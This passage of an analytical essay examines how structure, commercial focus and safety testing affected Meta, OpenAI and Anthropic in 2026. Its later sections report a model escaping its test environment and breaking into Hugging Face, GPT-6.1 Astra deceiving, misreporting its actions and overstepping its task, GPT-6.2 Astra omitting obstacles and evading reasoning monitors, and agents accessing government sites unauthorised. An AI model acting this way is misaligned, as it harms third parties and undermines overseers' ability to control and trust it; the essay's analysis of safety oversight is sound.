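By June, Meta's Applied AI unit had 6,500 people, and many of them were furious. *Inside the revolt at Meta's Applied AI unit* (Stan, 2026) describes engineers whom Meta had drafted to label data, and an employee who took over a company-wide livestream to insult an executive. Staff called the unit "the gulag", and even Bosworth reportedly described the reorganisation as "atrocious". The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter for software engineers, found similar resentment among Meta's core engineers, who felt the company had begun to treat them as a cost.

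The revolt suggests that a small lab's speed can depend on many people outside it. TBD Lab had about 100 researchers, and the unit that was supposed to help supply its models with training data had 65 times as many people. Models need people to prepare that data, test them on ordinary work and put them into apps. Meta spared its star researchers much of this work by assigning it to engineers who hadn't asked for it and had far less reason to stay enthusiastic.

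### Muse, Muse Wonder and the founders' account

Meta's biggest success of 2026 was a product, the personal AI agent Muse, which launched in the United States on 8 September. It became the most popular free app in Apple's store and passed 2.5 million downloads in about two weeks, according to figures from the research firm Sensor Tower that Witman cites.

Wang described Muse's origins in an interview translated in 虎嗅网's *Meta首席AI官Alexandr Wang披露Muse内幕* (2026). Early in the year, he and Nat Friedman, who ran the lab's product group, spent most of their free time for several weeks using OpenClaw, an open-source agent from outside Meta. Friedman told his agent that he wanted to drink more water, and it began watching him through a camera and praising him when he did. The team started a prototype of Muse in February and finished it in a week or two. They then spent seven months making it reliable,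 testing and training over 100 abilities one by one.

Friedman and Wang learned what their model should do in the way Bosworth recommends, by using a product day to day, although the product was someone else's. Zuckerberg had the prototype coach him in mixed martial arts, and he treats its feedback between rounds as a test of how quickly the model can process video.

In September Zuckerberg went further and argued that product needs should shape a model from the beginning. According to 华尔街见闻's *扎克伯格谈Muse*, he told the journalist Alex Heath that post-training alone can't teach a general model to follow someone's long-term goals or to handle private information properly. He gave the example of an agent that books a restaurant. It may know that its user is pregnant, but it shouldn't tell the restaurant without a reason. A company that trains its model mainly to write code may never teach it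 this discretion.

If Zuckerberg is right, "capability first, products later" is poor advice for a company that wants to sell personal agents, because some product needs should be addressed in pre-training. It would still make sense to keep the managers of feeds and advertising away from the lab, since they want a model that helps Meta's existing products, and a personal agent needed abilities that none of those products had required.

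Meta released Muse Wonder on 12 October and called it the lab's first frontier-class model. Zuckerberg and Wang discussed it the same day in *Muse Wonder*, an episode of the podcast Cheeky Pint (2026). Zuckerberg recalled that at the end of 2025, when Meta was about to commit "$100 billion, $200 billion" before anyone had seen the models, he asked Wang whether he was sure it would work. He also said that the lab trained its models "end-to-end to be good personal agents" and that Wang had focused on images and video from the start because people use Meta's services for them.

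Both men had good reason to tell it this way, because they were promoting a new model and a plan looks wiser after it succeeds. Zuckerberg's June 2025 memo does support part of their account, since it already named "personal superintelligence for everyone" as the goal. But that phrase was vague enough to fit almost any product, and it doesn't prove that anyone planned Muse in 2025. The interview also makes the quarrel with Cox and Bosworth look less like a choice between research and products. When the host asked whether Meta's stock of images and videos gave it an advantage in training, Zuckerberg said it was "very helpful". Wang may have objected more to using the company's data for advertising than to using it at all.

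### Too many changes at once

Between Llama 4 and Muse Wonder, Meta separated the lab, replaced its leaders, hired researchers on some of the highest pay in the industry, raised its yearly capital spending from $72.2 billion to at least $130 billion, and stopped releasing its main models openly. Any of these changes could have improved the models, and without a second lab run under the old arrangements for comparison, the effect of separating the lab can't be isolated.

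Meta said that Muse Spark matched the abilities of Llama 4 Maverick, its previous model, with less than a tenth of the compute. If so, more chips can't be the whole explanation for the improvement. But the saving could have come from better researchers working in Cox's old organisation, a year of published advances, or training on the outputs of rivals' models.

TBD Lab was only partly separate from the rest of Meta. It used Llama's code and depended on a longtime Meta employee for its compute, and Zuckerberg set its product goal. The separation mainly freed it from the daily influence of executives responsible for existing products. The case for this narrower protection is reasonable, since the lab produced a much better model than its predecessor while the advertising business kept growing without the lab's full attention.

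Muse is harder to reconcile with Wang's original position. Meta launched the app 34 days before releasing a model it was willing to call frontier-class, and the app topped the American download charts in less than two weeks. It may have been running on an early version of Muse Wonder, in which case the better model would explain some of the app's success. If it ran on a weaker model, Meta released its most popular AI product before its models had reached the frontier.

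## The view that the company should concentrate on one commercial use

At Meta, Wang and Bosworth disagreed over whether a better model or a better product should come first. A company can avoid part of that argument by picking one use that customers will pay for and moving people and compute to it from everything else. Revenue from the product then funds the model, researchers learn from its use where the model fails, and the company can quickly refuse managers who want chips for other work. OpenAI changed its focus twice in less than four months, first to ChatGPT and then to coding and office work. Anthropic had settled on coding much earlier, and by April 2026 its reported revenue had passed OpenAI's.

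### Why focus might help

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has made the fullest case for concentration. After the company closed its video app, Sora, he told Kantrowitz in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that its top two priorities were a personal assistant and an AI that solves hard problems. He said OpenAI wouldn't have enough compute even for those two. He also argued that "the sum of random vectors is zero," meaning that uncoordinated efforts cancel out, while aligned ones make progress.

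If each team's effort is a vector, a push with a size and a direction, then sixteen equally strong teams pushing the same way move a company 16 steps. If each team pushes in a random direction, the average result is zero, but on any one occasion the company typically ends up about four steps (the square root of 16) from where it began, in a direction nobody chose. Alignment therefore quadruples the distance, even when the leaders have picked the wrong direction.

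A clear priority also shortens arguments. Altman has said that Brockman stopped him from adding projects by asking, "Is this the most important thing?" The AI Corner's *Sam Altman and Greg Brockman finally talked. 10 things matter* says the question ended projects before too many people had a stake in defending them. Milgrom and Roberts's case for fixed rules applies here only if the chief executive doesn't keep changing the rule by memo.

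Users of the chosen product can also help improve the next model. In February 2026 OpenAI launched Codex 5.3, a coding model that drew on feedback about version 5.2, according to TBPN Digest's *Sam Altman on Codex 5.3, the Frontier platform* (2026). The new version was faster, and users could correct it during a task that lasted hours.

Brockman's argument is compatible with offering more than one product. Sora's models work differently from the GPT series, so OpenAI would have had to maintain two lines of research. OpenAI kept investing in ChatGPT's image generation, which uses the GPT architecture. On this reasoning, adding a second product that runs on the first model takes far fewer resources than developing a second kind of model, though the product still needs chips for serving.

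### The code red of December 2025

In May 2025 Altman announced on OpenAI's website that Fidji Simo would run the company's applications, and wrote that it could build products and infrastructure and operate a huge non-profit "all simultaneously". Later that year OpenAI released the Sora app and a web browser, Atlas. According to Chen in *High-wire act*, a reprinted New York Times report, employees often learned of Altman's plans from social media, and some used a private chat jokingly named "Making Sam's Tweets Reality" to discuss how to build what he had announced. Six current and former employees told the newspaper that ChatGPT's early success had lulled Altman into allowing distractions. OpenAI declined to comment.

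ChatGPT users complained that GPT-5, released in August, was colder and too cautious. Search Engine Land's *OpenAI hits pause on ChatGPT ads as CEO declares a 'code red'* notes that OpenAI had already declared a "code orange", the middle of its three internal levels of urgency, over ChatGPT's quality. Google then released Gemini 3.

On 1 December Altman raised the company's alert level to "code red". "We are at a critical time for ChatGPT," he wrote to staff in a memo described by The Information and reported the next day in Goldman's *Sam Altman declares 'Code Red' as Google's Gemini surges* (2025). MacRumors' *Sam Altman Declares 'Code Red' for ChatGPT, Delays OpenAI Advertising Plans* (2025) reports that he wanted better personalisation, image generation, speed and reliability. He postponed work on advertising, shopping agents and a more proactive assistant called Pulse. Bloomberg's *OpenAI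 CEO Urges 'Code Red' ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) separately cites a person familiar with the memo, who said it called for a "surge" on ChatGPT.

The order prioritized ChatGPT over income as well as research. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had been counting on advertising and other delayed projects to help it break even by 2030. Altman was betting that a better chatbot was worth more than early advertising revenue, which is sensible if users who leave for Gemini never return, since OpenAI could not earn advertising revenue from them later.

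*Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) described a long-standing divide inside OpenAI between winning over everyday consumers and achieving great research. Altman sided with the consumer business, telling staff to pause side projects such as Sora for eight weeks and improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", which include one-click ratings of its answers. Such ratings had significantly raised daily use in the past, but they had also helped make an earlier model, GPT-4o, so flattering that critics accused it of worsening some users' severe mental-health problems. Altman thought the company had dealt with the worst of this. Even so, feedback from a popular product is useful only if users reward good answers, and chat users can more easily reward flattery than programmers can reward code that doesn't run.

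A week later, OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, defended the code red in public. Nolan (2025) reports in *OpenAI COO Brad Lightcap says ‘code red’ will force the company to* that he told an audience it was "a way of forcing company focus", which he found refreshing at a company "doing a bazillion things". In the same session, he admitted that OpenAI did not offer businesses tools that employees could direct themselves and that also reached deep into a company's systems, such as coding assistants with access to the company's code. The code red did little to close that gap and may have widened it by delaying work on agents.

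It is hard to tell whether the code red worked. Within two weeks, OpenAI released GPT-5.2, the reasoning model Altman had promised, and by the spring ChatGPT had grown from 800 million weekly users to more than 900 million. But it had already been growing quickly. ChatGPT's share of visits to AI websites fell from 86.7% to 64.5% in the year to May 2026, while Gemini's rose from 5.7% to 21.5%, according to SimilarWeb figures in The Next Web's *OpenAI merges ChatGPT and Codex under Greg Brockman*. About half of that year had passed before the code red could have had much effect.

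### The turn to coding and office work

By March 2026 OpenAI's leaders were more worried about Anthropic. "We cannot miss this moment because we are distracted by side quests," Simo told a staff meeting, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Tangermann's *Panicked OpenAI Execs Cutting Projects as Walls Close In*. She called Anthropic's rise a "wake-up call" and complained that "fragmentation has been slowing us down", according to Built In's *A Look at OpenAI’s ‘Side Quests’*. On 24 March OpenAI announced that it would close Sora. Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026) noted that Sora used a lot of energy, lost money and had drawn complaints over deepfakes, so OpenAI, which was preparing to sell shares, had several reasons to drop it.

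Altman, Simo and the finance chief, Sarah Friar, had reviewed the company's projects and chosen Codex as the one to back, three people told the New York Times. In May Brockman took charge of all products and wrote to staff that OpenAI would merge ChatGPT and Codex into one service. The company also shelved a planned adult mode for ChatGPT and halted its science programme, The Next Web reported. It lost a planned $1 billion investment from Disney when Sora closed.

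Several projects changed places between December and the spring:

| Project | Code red, December 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | First priority | To merge with Codex |
| Agents | Delayed | First priority, with coding |
| Advertising | Delayed | In testing by March |
| Sora | Paused for eight weeks | Closed |
| Shopping | Agents delayed | Cut back to browsing for products |
| Image generation | To improve | Continued investment |

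The Next Web treats the changes as one retreat that began in December. That fits the list of cuts, which mostly grew, but not OpenAI's top priority. Agents went from deferred to top priority in under four months. An engineer who moved from agents to improving ChatGPT's speed in December could have been moving back by March. Quick decisions save time only if they last, and OpenAI hasn't disclosed how many people or chips it moved either time.

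In August, Altman told TIME, "We clearly had some missteps as a company" (Heath, 2026, *Inside OpenAI's Reboot*; quoted in eWeek's *OpenAI's Reset*, 2026). He named product direction and, within research, pre-training. His admission is unusually good evidence of past mistakes, because a chief executive preparing to sell shares has little to gain by inventing them. It is weaker evidence that the new direction was right, since admitting old errors also advertises a fresh start.

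A lack of commercial focus doesn't fully explain the second of Altman's errors. Choosing Codex over Sora can free chips for pre-training, but it can't improve the method. Brockman told Kantrowitz that a new base model, nicknamed Spud, contained perhaps two years of research. Much of that work therefore began long before anyone at OpenAI talked about side quests.

OpenAI narrowed its product line far more than its wider plans. eWeek found that the company was still pursuing its own chips, consumer devices and humanoid robots, and Brockman said Sora's research would continue as part of robotics. By August the company had paused its largest planned training run for safety reasons.

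### The researchers who left

The strongest objections to this focus came from people who wanted to study something else. The Irish Times' *OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits*, a reprint of a Financial Times report from early 2026, draws on accounts from ten current and former employees. Researchers at OpenAI apply to top executives for computing credits. Several people close to the company said that those who worked outside language models were often refused or given too little compute to test their ideas. A former senior employee described feeling like "a second-class citizen to the main bets".

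Giving a project too few chips can be worse than giving it none. Suppose an experiment needs 100 chips for a month to give a clear result. With 500 chips, a company can finish five such experiments in that month, but if executives split the chips evenly among ten, it finishes none. Advocates of focus could use this example to argue for refusing more requests outright, while critics could use it to argue for a protected budget big enough to finish a few unusual experiments each year.

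Jerry Tworek's case is the best documented. He led OpenAI's work on reasoning and left in January 2026 after seven years at the company, saying he hoped to pursue research that was "hard to do at OpenAI". He was interested in continual learning, in which a model keeps learning from new data without losing what it already knows. People close to him said the company's leaders rejected his requests for staff and compute, and that this ended in a stand-off with the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. But people familiar with the dispute said Pachocki doubted Tworek's scientific approach and thought language models were more promising. If so, OpenAI may have turned him down for scientific reasons, and might have done so even without a chatbot to protect.

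The newspaper linked two other departures to the same shift, though neither person seems to have complained about chips. Andrea Vallone, who worked on how models should behave, joined Anthropic. Two people familiar with her exit said OpenAI had given her the "impossible" mission of protecting the mental health of users who were growing attached to ChatGPT. Tom Cunningham, an economist, suggested that the company was moving from impartial research towards work that promoted it. Both complaints concern how a popular product affects a company's judgement, and more compute wouldn't have resolved them.

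Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, rejected the whole account. He said that long-term, foundational research still received most of the company's compute and investment and included hundreds of projects that researchers had started themselves. His reply is partly compatible with the complaint, because research on language models can be long-term and foundational. All the hundreds of projects could concern language models while Tworek's got nothing. The claim about compute is also hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimate that about half of OpenAI's compute spending in 2025 went to running models for users. If that estimate is roughly right, Chen's claim holds only if almost all the remaining compute counts as foundational research, including the compute used to train models for sale.

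ChatGPT's history gives the critics a good example. Brockman recalled in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* that OpenAI had to pay about 200 people to test it before its release in 2022. He expected the more capable GPT-4 to succeed and saw ChatGPT mainly as a way to get the infrastructure ready. If executives had picked a single commercial use that autumn, they might easily have picked a different one. Still, ChatGPT ran on the language models that OpenAI already considered its main bet, so the example supports trying odd products more than funding a different kind of model. Brockman answered "absolutely, yes" when Kantrowitz asked whether OpenAI might miss something by doubling down on text.

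### Too much ChatGPT or too little attention to products

Critics have given nearly opposite explanations of what went wrong at OpenAI. The researchers thought it gave too much priority to its main product. Altman regretted its product direction, and Brockman told Kantrowitz that OpenAI had neglected the "last mile of usability". He said its models had the best results in programming contests but had never been exposed to the messy code that real companies use.

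A company can give its chatbot so many chips and so much of its leaders' attention that both its research and its other products suffer, including tools that programmers would pay for. In September 2026, Stratechery's interviewer asked whether ChatGPT's popularity had used up chips and made OpenAI late to business customers. Brockman accepted that there was "some truth" in the claim that OpenAI was late. He also conceded that people who use a chatbot in place of a search engine may not benefit much from a more intelligent model. If they don't, researchers won't learn much from their ratings about how to build one.

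Brockman called ChatGPT's billion users an investment whose value will grow as they learn to hand tasks to agents. Jenny Xiao, an investor at Leonis Capital, argued in the Financial Times that OpenAI's advantage had moved from research to its users' habits, which rivals would find harder to copy. Habits do protect a company while it catches up, but ChatGPT's falling share of web traffic suggests that they protect OpenAI less than she thought.

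The two explanations conflict when someone has to assign the next thousand chips. The researchers would use more of them for ideas that may not make money for years, while Simo and Brockman would use them for Codex. Agreeing about the past doesn't resolve that disagreement. The 2026 change of focus helped programmers and office workers but had no obvious benefit for continual learning.

Brockman's dates also complicate the claim that OpenAI's coding improved because the company narrowed its focus. He said the company got "very serious" about real-world programming in the middle of 2025, when it built training tasks around messy code and interruptions. That was before the code red and long before Simo's speech, while OpenAI was still preparing to launch Sora and Atlas. By the time of the interview, he thought Codex had caught up with its competitors except in designing user interfaces. He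 had an obvious interest in saying so, but if he was even partly right, a well-chosen team made much of the progress while the company was still dividing its attention among several products.

### Anthropic's early choice of coding

Anthropic made a similar choice when it had far fewer customers, settling on coding as its capability priority before Cherny built Claude Code. In its code red, OpenAI prioritized a product instead, which left open whether the underlying model should become friendlier, faster or better at long tasks.

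Anthropic's revenue reached $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, 14 times the figure for a year earlier, according to *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* (Rijo, 2026), a summary of the company's IPO filing. Menlo Ventures, which surveyed 495 American business decision-makers in November 2025, estimated that Anthropic received 40% of companies' spending on language models, up from 12% in 2023, and 54% of their spending on coding. Menlo Ventures is an investor in Anthropic, as AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* points out.

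Coding customers also seem to be worth more than others. Rijo (2026) reports in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* that business users who don't write code with Claude bring in less than $75 a month each on average, while 11,900 customers spend over $100,000. If the larger figure is for a year, one such customer brings in as much as more than 110 non-coding users.

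Coding has a further advantage that few other uses share, because AI developers are programmers and can use the tools they sell. A video app might earn as much as a coding tool, but it wouldn't help them write the next training program. Claude now writes 90% of its own code, according to the headline of LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026). In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the filing as a plan to have AI build better AI, with a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails.

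In return, Anthropic accepted a narrower business. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) calls Claude Code the company's main defence against competitors but also a risk, because revenue would suffer if companies stopped buying more coding AI or split their spending among specialised tools. In June, Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reported that businesses were starting to worry about the cost, and an early investor in Anthropic thought the risk worth watching. Mowshowitz notes that the company's growth slowed in the third quarter.

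Dependence on a few large buyers is a less serious problem than it first appears. According to Sacra, Anthropic's five biggest customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and none supplied more than 10%. Their combined share fell to 21% in the third quarter.

Anthropic also gave up, or at least postponed, a mass audience like ChatGPT's. Axios' *Anthropic's growing pains mount ahead of OpenAI showdown* (2026) reported that a public dispute with the Pentagon helped Anthropic's app briefly reach the top of Apple's American store. It also described anger in April among individual subscribers who found Claude Code missing from the $20 plan. Anthropic called this a limited test, but the episode showed how easily people on cheap plans can come to feel secondary at a company that earns most of its money from businesses.

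### Focus or a good choice

Anthropic's success doesn't show that focus pays in general. Suppose there are four possible uses and nobody knows which will succeed. A company that puts everything into one use earns $100 million if it picks the right one and $10 million if it doesn't. A company that divides its effort earns $30 million whichever use succeeds. A focused company that chooses at random earns $32.5 million on average (0.25 × 100 + 0.75 × 10), only slightly more than the divided one, and three times out of four it earns much less. But if any focused company picks the right use, the richest company will be a focused one, and anyone who studies only the winner will conclude that focus made it rich.

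The average rises to $55 million if the company has an even chance of picking the right use. In this example, most of the benefit comes from choosing well, and focus increases it. Anthropic's choice of coding was better than a random one because the company had a sound reason to expect that coding would help it build models. Nobody there seems to have foreseen how large the coding business would become.

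The other companies' experience supports the same conclusion. Google was largely united around search and chat in 2025, and it fell behind in coding. OpenAI made ChatGPT its top priority in December but had a different one by March. Neither case is a clean test, because OpenAI gave its first choice only a few months and was also behind in pre-training, but both show that determined leaders can agree on a priority and soon regret it.

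Focus itself still has some merit. Anthropic had only about two-thirds as much compute as OpenAI at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimates, but it overtook OpenAI in revenue within months. A company with fewer chips than its rival probably couldn't have done that while also running a video app, a browser and a social network.

Timing also mattered, and a late imitator can't copy an early start. PitchBook estimates that a lead on benchmarks loses half its value in six to twelve months, whereas customers' switching costs last longer. OpenAI's annualized revenue grew from $24 billion in April 2026 to about $40 billion in August, and in July its business revenue passed its consumer revenue for the first time. Anthropic's annualized revenue grew from $30 billion to more than $65 billion over the same period. The companies may calculate these figures differently, but the gap between them widened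 from about $6 billion to about $25 billion during OpenAI's first months of concentrating on the same customers.

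## The view that compute, technical setbacks and safety tests matter more than structure

OpenAI's choice of customers can't explain everything that happened to its models in those months. In August 2026 the company disclosed that it had halted some of its most important training for two weeks, and in September it cancelled a flagship model planned for October. Both decisions followed safety problems that would have been just as serious if OpenAI had still been concentrating on ChatGPT. Sceptics of organisational explanations think many releases are late for reasons other than company structure. They argue that training runs can give disappointing results, chips can run short, and a dangerous model should be held back however well a company's units get along.

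### Why quarrels may get too much of the blame

Training a frontier model is partly an experiment, and it can fail even when managers agree on priorities. Google had already put coding first when it changed Gemini 3.5 Pro's training data in June, and the results were still disappointing. Agreement also doesn't increase the supply of chips, so settling Google's dispute over them would only move chips between DeepMind and Cloud.

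Reporters hear more about quarrels than about failed experiments. A former employee can quickly describe a bad meeting in terms any reader will understand, but would need confidential test results to explain why a training method produced a model that misreports its own work.

A report of quarrelling employees is weak evidence that a company's structure delayed a release if quarrels are also common when the cause is technical. Suppose reporters would find quarrels in 90% of structural delays and 80% of technical ones. A reader who thought the two causes equally likely should raise the probability of a structural cause only from 50% to about 53% (0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8)) after reading about a quarrel. A report that a finished model had waited three weeks for a signature would be much stronger evidence, because it would rarely appear if the model wasn't ready.

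Internal disputes can also coexist with fast releases. Early in 2026, current and former OpenAI employees were complaining about losing compute and having projects refused. By September, the company was releasing models at "breakneck speed", according to Gangwar (2026) in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. It launched its new flagship, GPT-6 Astra, early that month and two more models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, about three weeks later.

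### OpenAI's training pause

In July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model escaped its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. On 18 August, OpenAI described its response in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It said it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had also shifted resources towards safety.

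OpenAI's second reason to slow Astra was cybersecurity. On 7 August it said it "cannot rule out" that the model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework. A model at that level can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required OpenAI to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards. OpenAI added that Astra was not the model that had broken into Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first public case of a frontier lab slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns.

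The new precautions took time and chips from research. Immediately after the break-in, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from working on any task in research clusters where they could run code or use tools that reached the internet. Staff then reviewed each task to decide whether it could safely resume. By 18 August, many of Astra's tasks were still waiting to move to more secure systems, and OpenAI was moving safety and alignment research first. (Alignment is the work of making models behave as people intend.) The company wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research".

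OpenAI also extended the automated monitoring of its models' reasoning and actions. It estimated that this added roughly 20% to the compute needed to run the monitored models, though the figure varied a lot between tasks. At that rate, a 60-day training run on a fixed set of chips could take up to 12 days longer. Reorganising the company would not remove the need for this extra compute, although managers can decide which unit gives up the chips.

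On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model had reached the Critical level and that the company had delayed parts of its development and release. OpenAI had restarted the large training run on 28 August but was still holding back some smaller experimental ones. It began releasing Astra on 3 September, at first only to businesses, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). That was 27 days after the cyber warning. OpenAI's post didn't give the original launch date, so it doesn't show how much of that time was due to delay.

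Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests for help with cyberattacks in OpenAI's tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. Some of the improvement must have come from work that began before the pause, since OpenAI credited Astra's better alignment to several long-running projects. The company also had an obvious interest in presenting a delay as caution. But it had little reason to make up the claim that the pause hurt its own research, and the break-in had embarrassed it publicly. The pause is therefore good evidence that safety work can slow a lab whose leaders badly want to release a model.

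### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

GPT-6.1 Astra was supposed to replace GPT-6 Astra in ChatGPT and Codex and to handle harder tasks with less human help. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had cancelled the October launch, and OpenAI confirmed this the same day. *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes described its actions inaccurately. According to Gangwar's summary of the Journal's report, the model also used outside tools and services in ways that went beyond its task, without asking permission.

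OpenAI's own researchers raised the concerns during internal testing. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and for telling users what work it had done. Kanchwala reported in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* that the model scored worse than its predecessor on two evaluations of these same failings.

Jain also said the model had improved on "laziness". NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) reports that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. A customer who leaves an agent to work overnight wants it to keep trying when something goes wrong, but a persistent agent may also ignore a limit that blocks its task. Side effects like this make teams' demands conflict inside one model,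 and a company with one unit would face them as much as a company with twelve.

The coverage attributes the decision to OpenAI as a whole. OpenAI's leadership has the final say under the Preparedness Framework, so Jain's team probably didn't make the decision alone. It isn't clear whether or how much the leaders hesitated. The news came a day before OpenAI's developer conference, where Gangwar thought the company might have announced the model. Brockman was also due at a White House event on AI that day. These events may have influenced when OpenAI spoke, but they give little reason to doubt the test results.

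Outlets disagreed about whether OpenAI had delayed the model or dropped it. NPR called the decision a delay, and Gangwar didn't rule out a later launch. Stanciuc relayed the Journal's report that OpenAI would instead work on making its next models safer. OpenAI kept releasing smaller models. Its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for GPT-6.1 Terra, is dated 26 October. Its *Introducing GPT-6.1 Terra* claims that this small model matched GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional computer tasks at a tenth of the price per token.

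Terra's release supports the sceptics, because OpenAI's structure could hardly have changed much in four weeks. The company approved a small model that passed its tests and withheld a large one that didn't. Terra's tests also covered whether the model respected warnings and avoided deceiving users, so OpenAI hadn't skipped those checks for smaller models.

The next flagship was GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes as a model for users' hardest projects. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document for the new models, is dated 17 November. If the launch came the same day, users got a new flagship 17 to 47 days later than they would have with an October release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

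*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the system card, which reports that GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. In some tests, it was also better at evading monitoring of its written reasoning. Mowshowitz already thought GPT-6 Astra was "pretty misaligned" and argued that similar scores on such tests mean OpenAI is losing ground. Leaving out an obstacle may be less serious than giving a false account of an action, and OpenAI disclosed the problem. Still, GPT-6.2 Astra passed even though it had become worse at one form of honest reporting, so someone had to judge how much dishonesty was acceptable in a product.

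Government testing could also delay a release for reasons unrelated to a company's internal units. The US government's voluntary early-access process may account for some of the 13 days between Gemini 4 Argon's announcement and its public release. But Google was also staging the release for its own reasons, so it isn't possible to tell how much government testing affected the date.

### How structure shapes a technical failure

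People who favour organisational explanations can accept all these events and still argue that structure determines who gets scarce chips, who hears about a failed test and who can stop a launch. Their best example is the Hugging Face break-in, since OpenAI officials were "caught unaware" by it, according to Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026).

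OpenAI already had much of what it needed to prevent the break-in. It later tested the safeguards that its public products had at the time of the break-in and concluded that they would have prevented it. Its internal monitoring focused on the work it considered riskiest and didn't cover every training run or test in which a model used tools. The model's behaviour was a technical failure, but people had decided where to apply the safeguards and monitoring.

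There can be good reasons to test a model without its usual safeguards. A safety team needs to know how well the model could carry out an attack, and it can't measure that if the model refuses to try. But such a test needs stronger protection around it, which takes chips and engineers' time. If the research unit has to supply these while another unit gets the credit for safety, the research unit will tend to provide too little protection.

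After a technical accident, OpenAI introduced rules that changed who is alerted to problems. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system finding suspicious behaviour. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams together. They are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI's response was therefore partly organisational, which is hard to explain if structure had nothing to do with the accident.

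The argument that structure matters is weaker for GPT-6.1 Astra. Researchers found before launch that persistence was making the model overstep its limits, and the warning reached people who could act on it. Critics could say that a better-organised company would have noticed the problem during training. That is possible, but they would need evidence that someone noticed earlier and couldn't get others to listen.

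### Safety teams that advise and safety teams that approve

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can only advise on releases. The teams that receive the company's emergency alerts have something closer to a veto over training, because they are expected to stop the work when an alert leaves them unsure. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* doesn't identify who can accept the risk of an early private release, so outsiders can't tell whether a safety specialist has to agree.

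Suppose a company builds 100 models, of which 20 are unsafe. Its tests flag 18 of the unsafe models and eight of the 80 safe ones. If the safety team must approve every release and rejects every flagged model, the company releases two unsafe models and holds back eight safe ones.

Now suppose the team only advises, and executives overrule half of its warnings at random. The company then releases 11 unsafe models and holds back four safe ones. Executives with good judgement might instead overrule six of the eight false alarms and only two of the 18 correct warnings, so that the company releases four unsafe models and holds back two safe ones. The case for an advisory team therefore depends on executives knowing something the testers don't.

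They also have a financial reason to overrule too often. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $40 billion in August, or roughly $3.3 billion a month. Suppose delaying a flagship by a month costs 5% of a month's revenue, about $167 million, and the extra safety work cuts the chance of a $10 billion accident by two percentage points. The delay is worthwhile because it prevents $200 million of expected damage. But if half that damage would fall on outsiders such as Hugging Face, the company saves only $100 million and would be better off financially launching without the delay.

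Altman has publicly rejected that reasoning. Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) reports his view that OpenAI should not train or release a model without a credible case that people can control and monitor it. About a week after the interview appeared, the company again paused training of its most advanced models. It had disclosed that some agents had exceeded their instructions and accessed government websites without authorisation. OpenAI's behaviour that month fits Altman's promise, but his promise is weaker protection than a rule that would also bind his successor.

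Required approval has its own problems. A safety team that is blamed for accidents but not for lost sales will be too cautious, and giving it a veto gives every other unit a reason to lobby it. The veto also has little effect if the chief executive can replace the person who holds it or lower the standard for passing. Required approval and advisory review lead to different outcomes only when executives and the safety team disagree. No public account describes executives trying to overrule a recommendation to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, so the case provides little evidence about the advisory group's power.

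### Staff who don't want to release their strongest models

A disagreement of that kind may now be developing. On 24 November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies reportedly had models far more powerful than their public ones and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop.

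These accounts are anonymous, and "many" could mean a few dozen people or most of a research department. But they are harder to dismiss as complaints from people whose projects lost resources, because employees who own shares stand to gain from a successful launch and so have a financial reason not to oppose one. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases, so it at least agrees with its staff about the direction of the effect.

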